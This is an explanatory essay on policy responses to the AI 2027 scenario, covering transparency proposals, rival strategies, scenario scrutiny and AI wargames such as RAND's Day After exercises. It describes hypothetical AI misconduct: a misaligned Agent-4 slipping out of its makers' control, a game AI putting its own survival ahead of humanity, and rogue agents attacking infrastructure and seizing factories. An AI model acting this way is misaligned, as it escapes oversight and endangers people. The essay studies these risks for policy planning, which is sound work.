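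Kokotajlo also expected the company to bring in the White House. A president who learns of the project from a whistleblower might shut it down, but one involved from the start will probably see the whistleblower as a traitor. If he is right, employees can't rely on the executive branch to protect them, and they need a safe way to reach Congress or the public.

Kokotajlo used to think that openness would make rivals race harder. He changed his mind because he thinks they will race about as hard as they can anyway, and he expects the Chinese government to find out what is happening even if the American public doesn't. The Soviet Union found out about the Manhattan Project even though it was kept secret from Congress. The argument is weaker for OpenBrain's American competitors, who lack a comparable spy service and might learn something useful from an announcement that a capability is within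 reach.

Kokotajlo's recommendations were tentative. Company heads would promise publicly not to train AGI in secret. Once their systems reached set scores on certain tests, companies would publish the best results of their internal models and give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access. They would also keep an up-to-date public safety case (a written argument for why their systems won't cause a catastrophe) and let employees criticise it without asking permission. Kokotajlo admits these measures would help some bad actors, but he thinks they are worth it because 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower would go into checking the systems. That multiplier is a guess, and somebody would have to vet and monitor all those researchers.

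Some of these ideas are older than the story. In October 2024, Kokotajlo and the policy analyst Dean Ball wrote *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024) for TIME. They disagreed about SB 1047, an AI safety bill that California's governor had just vetoed, but found four measures they could both support:

- Companies would disclose a major new capability when they first observed it, without explaining how they achieved it.
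- They would publish the goals and principles they train their systems to follow.
- They would publish their safety cases, with redactions if necessary. Regulators would not have to approve them.
- Employees who reported violations of the law or extreme risks would get roughly the protection that SB 1047 had offered.

Under the first measure, the company's own safety plan would determine which capabilities count as major, so a company that wanted to keep a secret could set a high threshold.

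Kokotajlo endorsed these measures again after *AI 2027*. His essay on secret training had been in draft for a year, and the team was working on the story for much of that time, so he developed the proposals alongside it. *AI 2027* helps explain why he wants transparency and may persuade others to want it, but it isn't independent evidence that transparency would work.

The AI Futures Project's *What you can do about AI 2027* describes a world that is ready for an intelligence explosion. In that world, government agencies regularly interview the companies' top researchers, and companies report how much AI is speeding up their work. If a safety case isn't strong enough, the company holds off on building or deploying a better system. Companies log and monitor every request to an AGI from their own chief executives or the president, so that neither can secretly use it to seize power. The United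 States and China slow development together if safety requires it. This mostly describes a goal, and leaves open which law a legislator should pass first. The group gave a detailed answer later, in *AI 2040*.

In December 2025 the group published a guest post by Nick Marsh, *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, about what the American government should do in the next two or three years. The post isn't the group's official position, though most of its staff tentatively agree with it. Marsh uses four labels for the ways AGI might be developed.

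| Plan | Who controls development | What provides time for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | The United States and China, under an agreement each can verify | Both countries slow down |
| B | The American government, which works with willing projects and sabotages others | An American lead of at least a year |
| C | One or more companies with some concern about alignment | The companies' own lead |
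| D | Companies racing each other, with an unconcerned one in front | Very little: a handful of employees work on the risks |

Marsh thinks Plan A is by far the safest but the least likely, and that Plans C and D are currently the most likely. He looked for measures that would make Plan A more likely without doing much harm under the other plans.

Marsh proposes a joint committee of Congress that would spend two years investigating the possibility of an intelligence explosion, with its own staff and the power to subpoena company leaders. In *AI 2027*, Congress learns about Agent-4 from a newspaper, and a committee like this might have found out sooner. Marsh also wants a registry of where advanced AI chips are and who owns them.

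Third, he proposes that the government fund equipment that lets a data centre run approved AI models but not train new ones. Today, the surest way to verify a halt in training is to switch the chips off. AI companies would lobby hard against a shutdown because they would lose their main source of revenue. Fitting the equipment and checking that it stays in place would take a few thousand vetted installers and auditors.

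Marsh is less sure about several popular policies. Data centres that can keep out foreign spies seem like a natural response to the theft of Agent-2, and he agrees that they would make theft much less likely. But he notes that bad security works a bit like transparency, so very secure data centres might make a secret intelligence explosion more likely. Export controls deny China chips, but they also encourage smuggling, which would make a later agreement harder to verify. Looking only at the theft would miss these later effects.

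Other groups used *AI 2027* to support requests they were already making. On the day the story appeared, the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, summarised it in *AI Expert Predictions for 2027* (2025) and repeated a recommendation it had already sent to the Trump administration, which was to require national security audits of the most advanced AI systems. The group was not a neutral reader, since its founder, Thomas Larsen, co-wrote *AI 2027*.

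The group argues that America must act now whether superintelligence arrives in one year or ten, so its request doesn't depend on the 2027 date. The story does suggest what the audits would need to cover. OpenBrain gives outside evaluators the cheaper version of Agent-3 a week before release. One of them gets it to explain how to design a bioweapon, but the company releases it anyway. To change the outcome in the story, auditors would have to examine internal models well before release, and somebody would need the power to act on what they found.

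### Similar premises, opposed programmes

Several other writers start from much the same premises as *AI 2027*. They think AGI could arrive soon and lead quickly to superintelligence, and that America and China may race to build it, but they recommend very different policies.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, published the essay series *Situational Awareness* in 2024. According to *Radical Optionality*, he thinks the American government will eventually need to ban private companies from working on transformative AI and run an "AGI Manhattan Project" instead. A commission that advises Congress on China has also pushed for an AGI project. One of its members, Michael Kuiken, argues in Axios' *US China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) that it is critical for the United States to be the first mover.

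Aschenbrenner also assumes that America can build a big enough lead to make its AI safe before China catches up. If alignment takes two years and the lead lasts one, the government project will face the same choice as OpenBrain's committee. *What you can do about AI 2027* recommends his essays but says they underemphasise international coordination and the difficulty of alignment. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) takes a government-controlled project as its starting scenario and identifies seven safety features it would need to reduce the risks.

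Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue against such a project in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They think that if one country tried to build superintelligence, a rival would sabotage the project with cyberattacks or, if necessary, by bombing data centres. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and want governments to use the threat of sabotage to deter one another from racing.

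This works only if each country can see the other's progress in time and can stop it without starting a war. *AI 2027* is more pessimistic, because the American cyberattacks on DeepCent do little damage. Marsh worries that preparations for sabotage could lead China to harden its data centres or even attack first.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a draft agreement to halt the AI race in November 2025. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the size of training runs, monitors AI chips and restricts some research. MIRI assumes that researchers could not solve alignment in the time a national lead or a short pause would give them. A government that shares this assumption will see Aschenbrenner's project as a quicker way to lose control. To support the agreement, it also has to believe that inspectors could detect forbidden research, which may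 need far less equipment than a large training run.

These programmes rest on different assumptions about how hard alignment is, how China would respond and what inspectors could detect. *AI 2027* has to assume answers to such questions to tell its story, but it can't settle them, and its two endings even assume different answers about alignment. A reader who already agrees with Aschenbrenner could come away more convinced, because China steals the best model from a private company with poor security. A reader who agrees with MIRI could take the race ending as proof that nobody should build Agent-4 at all.

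### AI as normal technology

Some critics reject the premises. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, expect AI to spread gradually, as earlier general-purpose technologies did. They argue that organisations give a system important decisions only after it has proved reliable in less important ones. If a robot were told to get paperclips quickly and it stole them or ignored traffic laws, its owners would shut it down long before anyone gave it real power. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI systems can deceive people, but they treat this as an engineering problem. Testers can look inside a system, and better AI also helps to detect deception.

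Agent-4 is a difficult case for this argument. OpenBrain is both its maker and its first user, and the race gives the company a reason to hand over responsibility early, so the slow process of winning over cautious customers never begins. But Agent-4 is fictional, so it shows only where the argument could fail.

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that further research could show the true risk is zero. They contrast it with nuclear war, where more research is unlikely to remove the uncertainty. They also object to basing policy on estimated probabilities of an AI catastrophe, because there is no record of similar events and no precise model from which to derive them. Forecasters' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude.

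Instead, they want governments to invest in resilience, the ability to limit the damage when something goes wrong. They reject what they call nonproliferation, which means limiting who can obtain powerful AI through measures such as export controls, licences and bans on openly released models. They think it is infeasible to enforce because the necessary knowledge is already widespread, and that it could worsen the problems they worry about most, such as the concentration of power. They concede that open models could be disastrous if superintelligence is possible. Because each approach could do harm if the other view is right, they doubt that a compromise would work, although some measures, including transparency, help under both views.

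In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan propose a test for emergency measures. A government needs a stronger justification if it acts before there is evidence of harm, restricts people who aren't responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal process of making laws. They think restricting access to a dangerous model gains a few months at most, because open models catch up. They want governments to use that time to help find software flaws in hospitals and power grids, and to improve the screening of synthetic biology orders. They admit that this requires many agencies to cooperate, which the American government does badly.

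In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project disputes six claims from *AI as Normal Technology*. These include the claims that people will adopt advanced AI slowly, that controlling AI systems is enough without alignment, and that policymakers can give a risk low priority because it is speculative.

But when people from both groups spent two days at a July 2025 workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near future, they couldn't find any. The AI researcher Nicholas Carlini then drafted a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), which the others revised. In it, they agree that AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrives, meaning systems that can do virtually everything people can, just as well but faster and cheaper. They also agree that if companies developed and deployed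 such systems within a decade, the results would not be normal at all.

They disagree about whether this will happen. Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for strong AGI. Kapoor and Narayanan think nobody can build it in a laboratory, because it will need feedback from the real world, which limits how fast it can develop. They accept that they are more likely to be wrong if AI systems start to improve themselves.

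Both sides want companies to disclose their safety measures and want independent auditors to evaluate AI systems during and after training. They support stronger whistleblower protection and more technical expertise in government. They also agree that a rapid rise in AI capabilities would be dangerous if a company kept it secret. Kapoor and Narayanan can accept this without expecting it to happen, and they think transparency would be useful even if it never does. The joint statement is therefore a better argument for transparency than the story of Agent-4, which mainly persuades people who find Agent-4 plausible.

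The agreement is among six people and covers only general principles. It doesn't settle who would set the standard for an audit or what would happen if a system failed an audit. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that there had still been no concrete federal action on transparency, auditing or legal protection for safety researchers.

### Feasibility, cost and values

A story can make a good case that a problem deserves attention and that a government would need to act before a certain point, but it is a poor guide to whether the government's measure would work. In *AI 2027*'s slowdown ending, the United States and China verify their agreement partly with tamper-resistant devices on AI chips. These devices are expected to work because the story's very advanced AI systems are confident in the design. A government that wants an agreement before such systems exist needs engineers to build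 the devices and try to break them.

Stories also make it easy to underestimate a policy's downsides. Because OpenBrain's secrecy ends in human extinction, almost any disclosure rule seems worthwhile. But companies would have to follow the rule in every future, including the many in which nothing like Agent-4 appears. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance of a secret intelligence explosion, and that disclosure would then cut the chance of disaster by 10 percentage points. The rule would prevent a disaster in one future out of 200. That could easily justify some paperwork and the loss of a few trade secrets. Halting AI research for decades would need a much larger effect, or a much higher chance of disaster, to be justified, because it could also delay new medicines in the other 199 futures.

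Whether one in 200 justifies the sacrifice also depends on values. Some people think extinction would be almost infinitely bad because it would prevent all future lives, while others care mainly about people alive today. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a state should not restrict people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This objection is much stronger against a ban on research than against a duty to publish a safety case. Someone could accept all of *AI 2027* and still oppose MIRI's proposed halt because they think governments powerful enough to enforce it would be too dangerous.

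## Testing one proposal by writing out what happens next

Policy writers can also use a story to look for faults in a proposal they already have. The AI Futures Project described its method for this, called scenario scrutiny, in October 2025. The group was then working on what became *AI 2040*, and it chose to write another story partly to stress-test its own recommendations.

The writer tries to tell a plausible story in which the proposal makes things better. At every step, she asks what happens next and whether the world is in equilibrium. The group defines equilibrium as a state in which every actor has already done whatever best serves its interests, given what the others have done and the limits it faces. Real actors sometimes miss opportunities because they are ignorant or can't coordinate, and the writer can include such mistakes if she gives a reason for them.

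Suppose two governments agree to keep all AI training runs below a certain size. A hidden data centre would give either country a six-month lead, and inspectors would have a one-in-ten chance of finding it. A story in which neither country builds one is hard to believe. The writer can add better inspections, find a reason why a hidden data centre would be less useful, or let one side cheat and see whether the agreement survives.

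The group compares this to planning an invasion. If a general specifies which army takes which beach, by what date, and who holds off the counterattack, others can criticise the plan. That is much harder if the plan is only to land everyone and drive towards the capital. The story can be shorter than *AI 2027*, since the group thinks even one page is better than nothing.

Kokotajlo says people without a plan should do the exercise too. In an August 2026 interview, Lawfare's *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2040*, he said that anyone who expects society to muddle through should describe what that would look like. The description also helps people who do have a plan, because they need to know what would happen without their plan.

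### Vague goals and convenient assumptions

The AI Futures Project lists six weaknesses that a story can expose. One is that a proposal may consist mostly of "applause lights", the group's term for words nobody would object to. Its example is a call for democratic, multinational development of AGI. Anyone writing that story has to decide which countries take part, how they vote, and what happens when a country that loses a vote starts its own project. A proposer who can't answer these questions may only have been expressing approval of democracy. The group doesn't think every multinational proposal is empty, and answering the questions improves a proposal.

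Bad analogies are harder to notice because the history behind them is often correct. For example, past automation made societies richer and displaced workers moved into the new jobs it created, so it seems governments should respond to AGI with retraining programmes. The group asks what happens once AI has automated all knowledge work. Office workers might move to manual jobs, or to jobs where customers want a human. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has predicted that the new jobs will be "very people-centric". The writer then has to say whether there are enough of both kinds of job, and how long automated researchers need to build robots that can do the manual ones. A bookkeeper might spend two years training as an electrician, then work for only a year before robots can do the wiring.

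The analogy fails because earlier machines couldn't also do the jobs that displaced workers moved into. But this argument holds only if AI can do the new jobs soon after it takes the old ones. If AI takes over bookkeeping soon but can't wire a house for another 20 years, retraining the bookkeeper as an electrician is a good idea.

Many American AI strategies aim to beat China to AGI but include no plan for what should happen afterwards. The group quotes the pseudonymous writer Gwern, who imagines that America wins and that China responds with an emergency programme that will produce its own AGI within a year. America could use the year to hack Chinese AI projects, seek international approval for air strikes, license its AGI to China, or just enjoy fast economic growth until the Chinese systems arrive. These choices lead to very different worlds, and the goal of winning the race doesn't help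 in choosing between them. Aschenbrenner is an exception, since he would use the lead to make AI safe.

Other proposals rest on unstated optimistic assumptions. Often they assume that an actor will pass up an obvious advantage for no reason, for example that a country will sign an AI agreement and never look for a way around it. Readers can search for such assumptions by changing one fact at a time. They might suppose that alignment is much harder than the writer expects, that the head of the leading company secretly wants to be a dictator, or that AGI takes longer to arrive and China has time to build its own supply chain for AI chips. The last change would weaken a plan based on export controls. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, an American policy organisation, had already used scenarios to look for problems in AI legislation.

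### The pause that needed verification

The group's best example comes from its own drafting. The authors wanted the United States and China to agree to pause AI development before either country had a superhuman coder. When they got to that part of the story, they noticed that a robust agreement would be much harder to reach without verification technology, much of which did not exist.

The AI Futures Project's plan called for a pause by a certain point but did nothing to have the equipment ready by then. To fix this, the group added an earlier event to the story, a crash programme called "Operation Warp Speed for Verification", after the American programme that sped up the development of COVID-19 vaccines. The group says that writing the plan out in this way also changed its current policy priorities.

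The order of events matters because the equipment would take one to two years to get ready, according to *Introducing Plan A* (Alexander, 2026). If governments expected a superhuman coder in March 2029 and wanted the equipment before then, they would have to start work between March 2027 and March 2028, even with no time allowed for installing it. Most politicians might not yet see any need for a pause, but they could still fund the work because having the equipment would not commit them to using it.

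The problem could also have been found without writing a story. Three months earlier, *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) had argued that near-term research and policy changes could make later agreements cheaper to verify and less of a security concern. An engineer who listed everything a pause requires would probably have noticed the gap too. But the *AI 2027* team had already written about devices for verifying a treaty and still overlooked the problem until they had to fit the pause into a sequence of events.

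The crash programme needs separate scrutiny, since writing it into a story doesn't make it succeed. Cankaya, in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, describes the field as tiny and short of talent and funding, and found almost nobody in mainland China working on verification for an AI treaty. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware firm Amodo, describes the firm's pilot system, which runs on a rack of AI chips. The system repeats some of a data centre's work to check that the centre did what its owner claimed, a method called recomputation. Amodo has an obvious interest in the technology, and a system that works on one rack is a long way from one that two hostile governments would trust. More money would pay for more engineers, but each government would still have to believe that the other had not tampered with the equipment.

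### AI liability, for and against

A proposal can be clear and consistent and still miss the main problem. The AI Futures Project illustrates this with AI liability rules, which make developers pay for harm their systems cause. Under strict liability, developers must pay even if they were careful.

The group imagines that Congress passed a strict liability law in 2026 and then follows *AI 2027* to the point where OpenBrain has to choose between possibly losing control of Agent-4 and giving up its lead. The law does little to change this choice. Liability works because a company expects a court to make it pay later, but if Agent-4's successor kills almost everyone, no court will be left to do so.

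The law might have helped earlier in the story. A company worried about enormous damages claims might have fixed the cheaper version of Agent-3 before release so that it wouldn't give bioweapon advice. But a law that mainly makes public releases riskier could also encourage a company to keep its best systems to itself, which would add to the secrecy that causes so much trouble in the story.

Supporters of liability can reject the story. They may think the main danger is misuse, such as criminals using a released model to shut down a hospital's computers. The hospital can sue, the courts still work, and a company that expects to pay will test its models more carefully. In that story, liability makes the world better. The group accepts this reply because the two sides can then argue about which story is more plausible. It objects to people who do expect a race and misaligned AI but recommend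 liability anyway.

Supporters can also say that liability was only meant to solve part of the problem. The group accepts this too, and says that scenario scrutiny is most useful for "grand plan" proposals. Someone proposing a smaller measure should write a story in which it makes a difference, then ask how likely that story is and how far they had to bend their usual expectations to write it. But an unlikely story is not a reason to reject an easy precaution, just as people have good reason to buy a fire extinguisher even though a fire is unlikely.

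Alexander applies a tougher standard and wants people to treat *AI 2040* as a floor. When a politician promises job retraining, they should ask whether she has a vision of where AI development ends up, and whether it is as good as the one in *AI 2040*. That is a reasonable question for a presidential candidate, but a legislator amending a training budget doesn't need a plan for superintelligence. Kokotajlo was more modest, telling Lawfare that the method was mainly for ambitious visions of how to handle AI rather than the text of particular bills.

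### What success and failure show

The AI Futures Project considers it "a big red flag" if the writer can't come up with a plausible story in which the policy solves the hard problems. But having such a story "isn't enough" to show that the policy is good overall. The group compares the story to the documents a construction firm submits when it bids for a contract. A client can reasonably reject a bid that lacks a blueprint, a cost breakdown and structural calculations, but wouldn't hire a firm just because it had submitted them.

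If an author can't write a convincing story in which a policy works, how much that counts against the policy depends on the author's skill. Suppose that 50 out of 100 proposals would improve the world. A skilled author writes convincing stories for 45 of the good proposals and 20 of the bad ones. She fails with 35 proposals, of which 5, or about 14 per cent, are good. A less imaginative author succeeds with 25 of the good proposals and 15 of the bad ones. He fails with 60, of which 25, or about 42 per cent, are good. That is not much lower than the 50 per cent he started with, so his failures are only weak evidence against the proposals.

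Success is also some evidence that a proposal is good, since 45 of the skilled author's 65 successes (69 per cent) involve good proposals. But an author who could make any policy look good would learn nothing from succeeding.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* team tried to write a longer slowdown and failed, but *AI 2040*, which four of the same people co-wrote, delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In *AI 2040*, the two governments reach their agreement in 2029, before AI has fully automated AI research, whereas in *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's committee votes when Agent-4 already exists. The earlier failure was therefore evidence against starting late rather than against long delays. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that *AI 2040* is also deliberately optimistic about the American government's choices, which made the longer delay easier to write.

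A story might therefore fail because of the policy, the starting conditions or the author. To find out which, someone can start the story earlier or ask a supporter of the policy to write it. If several capable people, including some who wanted the policy to work, fail for the same reason, the policy is probably bad.

People also disagree about what is plausible. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, writes that the strongest and loudest objection to the plan in *AI 2040* is that superintelligence isn't coming any time soon. The journalist Timothy B. Lee found the whole scenario so implausible that he wasn't sure where to start. Readers like him will reject any story about delaying superintelligence, but might easily accept one about retraining bookkeepers. Scenario scrutiny can show whether a plan makes sense given its premises, but it won't persuade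 anyone to accept those premises.

### What the method costs

The AI Futures Project acknowledges that scenarios have drawbacks. A story has to choose one path, and it would be awkward to write that the United States nationalises AGI "with 38% probability". Readers can't easily tell which details the argument depends on, so they may end up arguing about trivial ones. The group thinks footnotes, expandable boxes and supplements help.

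A story also takes longer to read than a list of principles. The group thinks the extra time may be worth it because stories are more engaging and easier to understand, but it advises giving busy policymakers a short list of the main ideas.

Writers can also become more confident while remaining confused about parts of the story they skipped. The group argues that abstract arguments leave even more confusion, and that outside reviewers can find what the writers missed. *AI 2040* missed some things. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that he may regret having almost nothing important happen before the agreement with China. He now thinks a deal would be more likely if America had already begun serious regulation at home.

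The critical post *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points to another gap. The American and Chinese leaders bargain over which training practices to ban, but the scenario gives them little beyond bargaining power for settling such disputes. The AI Futures Project replied that even this relatively loose arrangement would improve significantly on the status quo. That may be true, but it doesn't explain how the leaders would settle their disputes.

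Séb Krier complained more generally that the plan reminded him of ones he had been hearing for nearly a decade, "but filled with more details". In 2018, when he worked for the British government, an AI safety organisation told him that researchers should solve alignment and then hand the solution to the United Nations. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* answers that this is nothing like the group's plan, in which private companies solve alignment step by step under regulation. The added detail at least lets readers check whether the two plans differ.

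The group considers anchoring perhaps the biggest risk. A writer's best guess about the future may still be unlikely, and working it out in detail can make it feel more probable than it is. Psychologists use the term "simulation heuristic" for the tendency to judge events as more likely when they are easy to imagine. The group recommends writing several scenarios and choosing policies that would also work in other plausible futures. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* describes methods that start from several futures and evaluate strategies across all of them. Scenario scrutiny starts from one plan and looks for its weak points, so a writer who uses only this method could end up with a plan that works in only one scenario.

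People also have little reason to use the method fairly. The AI Futures Project explains in *AI 2040* that scrutinising a favourite policy may reveal awkward problems, while scrutinising a rival's takes a lot of work for little rhetorical gain. The group asks critics to compare its plan with the best existing alternative rather than an imagined one that requires no hard choices. But *AI 2040* does not make a fair comparison either. In a discussion of the scenario, one of its authors said that the short stories about rival plans were less detailed than the main one and had no definite outcome. A rival plan might look worse there because nobody had worked out how to fix its problems.

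### Leaders who don't follow their country's interests

One reader objected that asking whether the world is in equilibrium makes no sense with a president like Donald Trump, whose tariffs and export controls seem to come from ego or whim. The reader was sure that American policy would change if Xi Jinping insulted Trump's AGI efforts on television, even though neither country's interests would change much. The AI Futures Project replied that it uses the question as a "sanity check" and doesn't claim the world is in equilibrium. It counts against a plan if the plan works only when a major actor behaves very differently than its incentives suggest, though the plan's author can still argue that the president will be irrational in the required way.

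The objection is weaker if the writer thinks about the incentives of people instead of countries. A president may want to win an election or look strong, even when that harms the country. Another reader, commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement of *AI 2040*, made a similar point, that politicians "follow a different rationality". This reader noticed that the scenario leaves out the possibility of the American government taking over the AI companies, which could be popular with voters who dislike them. The equilibrium question is meant to find untaken opportunities like this one, and the reader found it by considering what a candidate would gain.

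Incentives of any kind do little to predict what a person will do on a whim. A writer can partly deal with this by writing a step twice, once with the president keeping the agreement and once with him abandoning it after an insult. If the plan collapses in the second version, it depends on one person's mood, and the writer can look for a law or institution that would keep it working.

Alexander explains that in *AI 2040*, America makes only good choices because the authors decided it would, while other countries behave naturally and try to thwart America when they have a reason to. The scenario therefore tests whether the plan would work if the American government adopted it, but not whether the government would adopt it.

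Willing leaders may also lack the power to act. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's original post argued that every scenario rests on unstated assumptions about who can decide, who can overrule them and who will comply without enforcement. A president might want AI companies to publish all their research but need Congress to pass a law first. A scenario in which the companies publish a month later leaves out the hardest step, which is getting that law passed.

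### A checklist for readers

To judge someone else's scenario scrutiny, a reader can ask:

- What would happen in the same story without the policy?
- Who has the legal power to take each step, and why would they want to?
- Would everything the policy needs exist by the time the story uses it?
- Where does the story skip over how people reached a decision or got a technology to work?
- Which premises would a sceptic reject, and would the policy still help if the sceptic were right?
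- Did the author work out rival policies in the same detail?
- If the author couldn't write a successful story, has a supporter of the policy tried?

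## Testing a proposal with people playing the actors

Someone who writes a scenario alone has to decide how every rival will respond to her policy. If her treaty needs China to accept inspectors, she will probably think of reasons for China to accept them, while a Chinese official might have better reasons to refuse. She can ask whether the actors would really behave this way, but she has to answer that herself. She also knows every actor's secrets, which makes it hard to judge what each would do without knowing the others' secrets.

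In a tabletop exercise, a different person plays each actor. The player representing China doesn't know what the American president is planning and has no reason to want the treaty to succeed. The AI Futures Project says its exercise is useful partly because players follow the incentives of their roles. Players also think of moves that an author might not. In one exercise, unlike in *AI 2027*, the misaligned AI systems refused to build superintelligence because they doubted they could control it.

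### The AI Futures Project's exercise

The AI Futures Project has run its exercise more than 30 times. A game takes four hours and needs 8 to 14 players. Past players have included researchers at leading AI companies, congressional staff and journalists. The game starts in April 2027 of the *AI 2027* scenario, when China can already run a stolen copy of the leading American AI.

In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, the AI researcher Steven Adler describes a game with about a dozen people. One played the American president, another his chief of staff, and a third the entire AI safety community. Other roles include China and the head of the leading AI company. Each round lasted 30 minutes and represented a few months, with AI advancing at the pace of *AI 2027*. A facilitator from the group guided the game.

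Adler played the AI. He started by rolling dice to determine its values, and got an AI that was not evil but would put its own survival ahead of humanity's interests if it had to choose. Adler points out that a real superintelligence would probably make better plans than he did. A policy that can't stop an AI played by Adler therefore probably can't stop a real one, but stopping him is a much easier test.

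Most games end with superintelligence. Sometimes the governments do little and the leading company takes over, and sometimes the AI turns out to follow human intentions. Every game includes cyberattacks, some include an invasion of Taiwan, and a few end in a world war. Cyberattacks and slow governments also feature in *AI 2027*, which drew on these games. Because the games use the scenario's starting point and pace, they can give an idea of what people might do if its dates were right, but they can't confirm those dates.

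### Intelligence Rising

Researchers at Cambridge, Oxford and elsewhere developed another game, Intelligence Rising, mainly for teaching. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, totaling almost 200 hours. Most had 8 to 12 players, but the five held at conferences had 20 to 60.

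Two of the four teams play the American and Chinese governments, and the others play technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn represents two years. A team chooses two policy actions, which it can invent freely, and decides which AI research to pursue. Teams commit to their moves without seeing the others' and can keep some of their own moves secret. The facilitator then rules on what happens. A team that builds the most advanced AI usually has to roll dice to find out whether that AI is safe.

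The three facilitators compared their recollections and identified 12 recurring patterns. Companies tell governments how important safety is but often neglect it until late in the game. Governments mostly react to problems that have already appeared, and their players struggle to invent effective regulations. The side losing the race often attacks the leader. Disrupting the supply of chips slows AI progress without stopping it, and makes the world less stable. Theft of AI models or research secrets is among the most common events.

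The games in which players agreed to slow down or develop advanced AI jointly are particularly relevant to anyone proposing a treaty, though there were only a few. The facilitator asked each party in secret whether it would comply, and made cheating harder if the players had put more effort into verification. Usually at least one party with a lot of AI research capacity cheated. Still, games in which players paused before reaching AGI often ended better. Gruetzemacher and colleagues recommend combining binding agreements with technical verification, and building trust over years instead of negotiating in the last few turns.

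The paper reports several limits to the study. The facilitators designed the game, ran it and co-wrote the paper, and they had discussed their experiences with one another. Only 17 of the 43 games had a completed record form. Players tended to be young, well educated and affluent, and the game focuses on big companies even though start-ups were developing some of the most innovative AI.

Some of the patterns also come partly from the rules. For example, the facilitators observe that nationalising AI companies is easier in China than in America. But when the American team tries to nationalise them, the facilitator requires extra checks that represent opposition from Congress or the companies' lawyers. The observation may well be correct, but the games provide little independent evidence for it.

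The games suggest that people who are told to win under these rules tend to race. That is a reason to worry about real companies only if their incentives are similar, so *Seeing the future of AI* (Axios, 2025) goes too far in reporting that the project "validates growing alarm" about runaway competition.

### RAND's crisis meetings

RAND's "Day After" exercises cover a single crisis. In a typical two-hour game, 10 to 16 people play the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the American president in an emergency. The facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four games in 2025 that used a scenario called Robot Insurgency. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former American officials and the rest were analysts from RAND and other organisations. Eleven of the officials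 played in the same game.

The game opens with a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. The attack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. The players discuss what to do, and then the story moves forward a week. They learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack and are spreading around the world and taking over factories. The agents' motives are unknown.

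What the players wanted to do depended on whom they blamed:

| Suspected attacker | Response the players favoured |
|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and try to pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, such as around Taiwan |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition, preferably including China |
| A rogue AI | Cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks |

The players badly needed to know who was behind the attack, because America could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help. They also looked for steps that would make sense in every case, such as protecting critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating suspect data centres and preparing to disable dangerous robots.

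The players thought the government couldn't analyse an unfamiliar AI system quickly, because most of the experts work for private companies. They didn't know which infrastructure to disconnect first, or how to shut down the riskiest machines without shutting down all of them. A selective shutdown would require help from manufacturers, some of them abroad. Some players suggested building physical off-switches into the machines, though two groups worried about security and civil rights. The players also wanted backup communications and a response plan written before the crisis.

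These gaps matter even if a robot insurgency never happens, because a hostile government could use AI to mount a similar attack. But a player who says the government has no plan may be unaware of one that exists. RAND's findings are best used as a list of questions for the responsible agencies, and someone still has to work out what each new capability would cost.

### Comparing games with and without a policy

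Researchers can test a measure by running the same game with and without it. Suppose the measure is a rule that AI companies must tell the government as soon as an AI system can take over their coding. The researchers first choose a decision that the rule should affect, such as whether the president orders the company to stop using the system until outsiders have tested it. Then they include the rule in a random half of the games.

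Everything else should stay as similar as possible, including the starting date, background briefing and pace of AI progress. The researchers could roll the dice for the AI's values in advance and use each result in one game with the rule and one without. They would need new players each time, because people who had played before would know what was coming. Ideally, the facilitator wouldn't know which result the researchers hoped for.

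A notetaker would record what the player acting as president decided, what she knew at the time and what reason she gave. If presidents order a stop more often in games with the rule, and say that the company's report persuaded them, the researchers have some evidence of how the rule works. The game's outcome is less informative, because many other decisions and dice rolls affect it.

The number of games needed depends on the size of the rule's effect. Suppose the president orders a stop in 30 per cent of games without the rule and 60 per cent with it. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the researchers would need about 40 games of each kind. For an increase from 30 to only 40 per cent, they would need about 350 of each. For an increase from 20 to 80 per cent, about a dozen of each would be enough. These numbers refer to games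 rather than players because people at the same table influence one another.

Eighty two-hour games with 12 players each would take 1,920 player hours. Rich Girven of RAND reported that his team had run 52 games in a year, across nine scenarios, for more than 1,400 player hours. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten games about the accidental release of an AI-generated virus, with 119 participants in total. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the total in the hundreds. Testing for a large effect therefore seems feasible if an organisation like RAND runs enough games of one scenario.

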